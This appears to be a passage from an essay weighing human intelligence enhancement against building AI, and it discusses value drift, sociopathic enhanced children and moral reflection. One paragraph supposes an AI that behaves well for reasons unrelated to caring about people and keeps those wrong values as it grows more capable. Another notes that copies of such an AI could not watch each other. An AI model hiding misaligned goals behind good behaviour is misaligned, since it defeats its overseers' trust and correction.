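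*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* replies to Millidge that more similar minds have more similar values. If values change smoothly with a mind's structure, and people who grow up in present societies have fairly good values, then slightly modified people in slightly modified societies should have fairly good values too. The essay compares three ways of becoming more capable, which are taking a course in linear algebra, having gene therapy that changes one variant to help you learn, and handing over your life to a new mind trained from scratch. Most people would be far more nervous about the last.

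This argument supports taking small steps, but it doesn't show that human values are especially durable. A slightly improved AI also resembles the AI before it, so the same reasoning would predict that its values last. Many small changes can also add up to a large one. The parity objection seems to succeed if the only question is whether values survive.

The remaining claim is that humans start with better values. Defenders of the plan often suspect that an AI that behaves well does so for reasons unrelated to caring about people. If they are right, an AI could keep its values intact through any increase in intelligence and still be dangerous, because its values were wrong from the start.

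Millidge denies that humans have much of an advantage here. He argues that the values people most want an AI to have, such as fairness and concern for others, are largely cultural. People pass them on in language, and language models already have a strong grasp of them. Humans' inborn drives also include selfishness and a desire for status, which an AI might be better off without.

The Iowa patients who were injured as adults knew the social rules but often failed to act on them, which is some reason to doubt that understanding morality is enough to make someone act morally. But an AI need not be motivated the way a human is, so we cannot infer from these patients whether its moral knowledge would guide its actions.

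Humans don't all start with good values either. Millidge asks what anyone would do if 10% of the enhanced children turned out to be brilliant sociopaths, since executing them, imprisoning them for life or forcibly changing their minds would all be terrible. A participant in the discussion of the reply thought that 1% was more likely, and that the other enhanced people could cope. In a team of 50, the chance of at least one sociopath is 39% at the 1% rate and over 99% at the 10% rate. But the team's members can watch each other, a safeguard that a million copies of one badly motivated AI would lack because they would all have the same fault.

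Even enhanced people with good values might not do what the plan requires. One of Benson-Tilsen's counterarguments is that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser, like a three-year-old who gained an adult's strength but not self-control. Many enhanced people might work on more powerful AI because it is interesting and well paid. One commenter pointed out that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI.

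The parity objection can also be made about moral progress. Millidge notes that most past societies would see today's values as a disaster, and expects the values of enhanced humans to drift just as far. If whatever enhanced humans conclude after reflection is correct, it is unclear why the same should not be true of an AI. The essay replying to him argues that humanity's own reflection has a special claim to show what humanity should value, which a newly made mind's conclusions lack. On this view, history matters in itself. Even if enhanced humans and an AI reached the same conclusion, only the humans would have reached it by developing values that were already ours.

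The participant who expected few sociopaths would be content to hand the future to about ten enhanced clones of himself. Doctors would raise each clone's intelligence by changing different genetic variants, so that any harmful side effects would not affect all ten in the same way. The precaution is ingenious, but cloning would preserve only what he got from his genes. Ten clones of Ruth would probably share much of her temperament, but none of them would have worked as a nurse on her ward or grown up with her brother.
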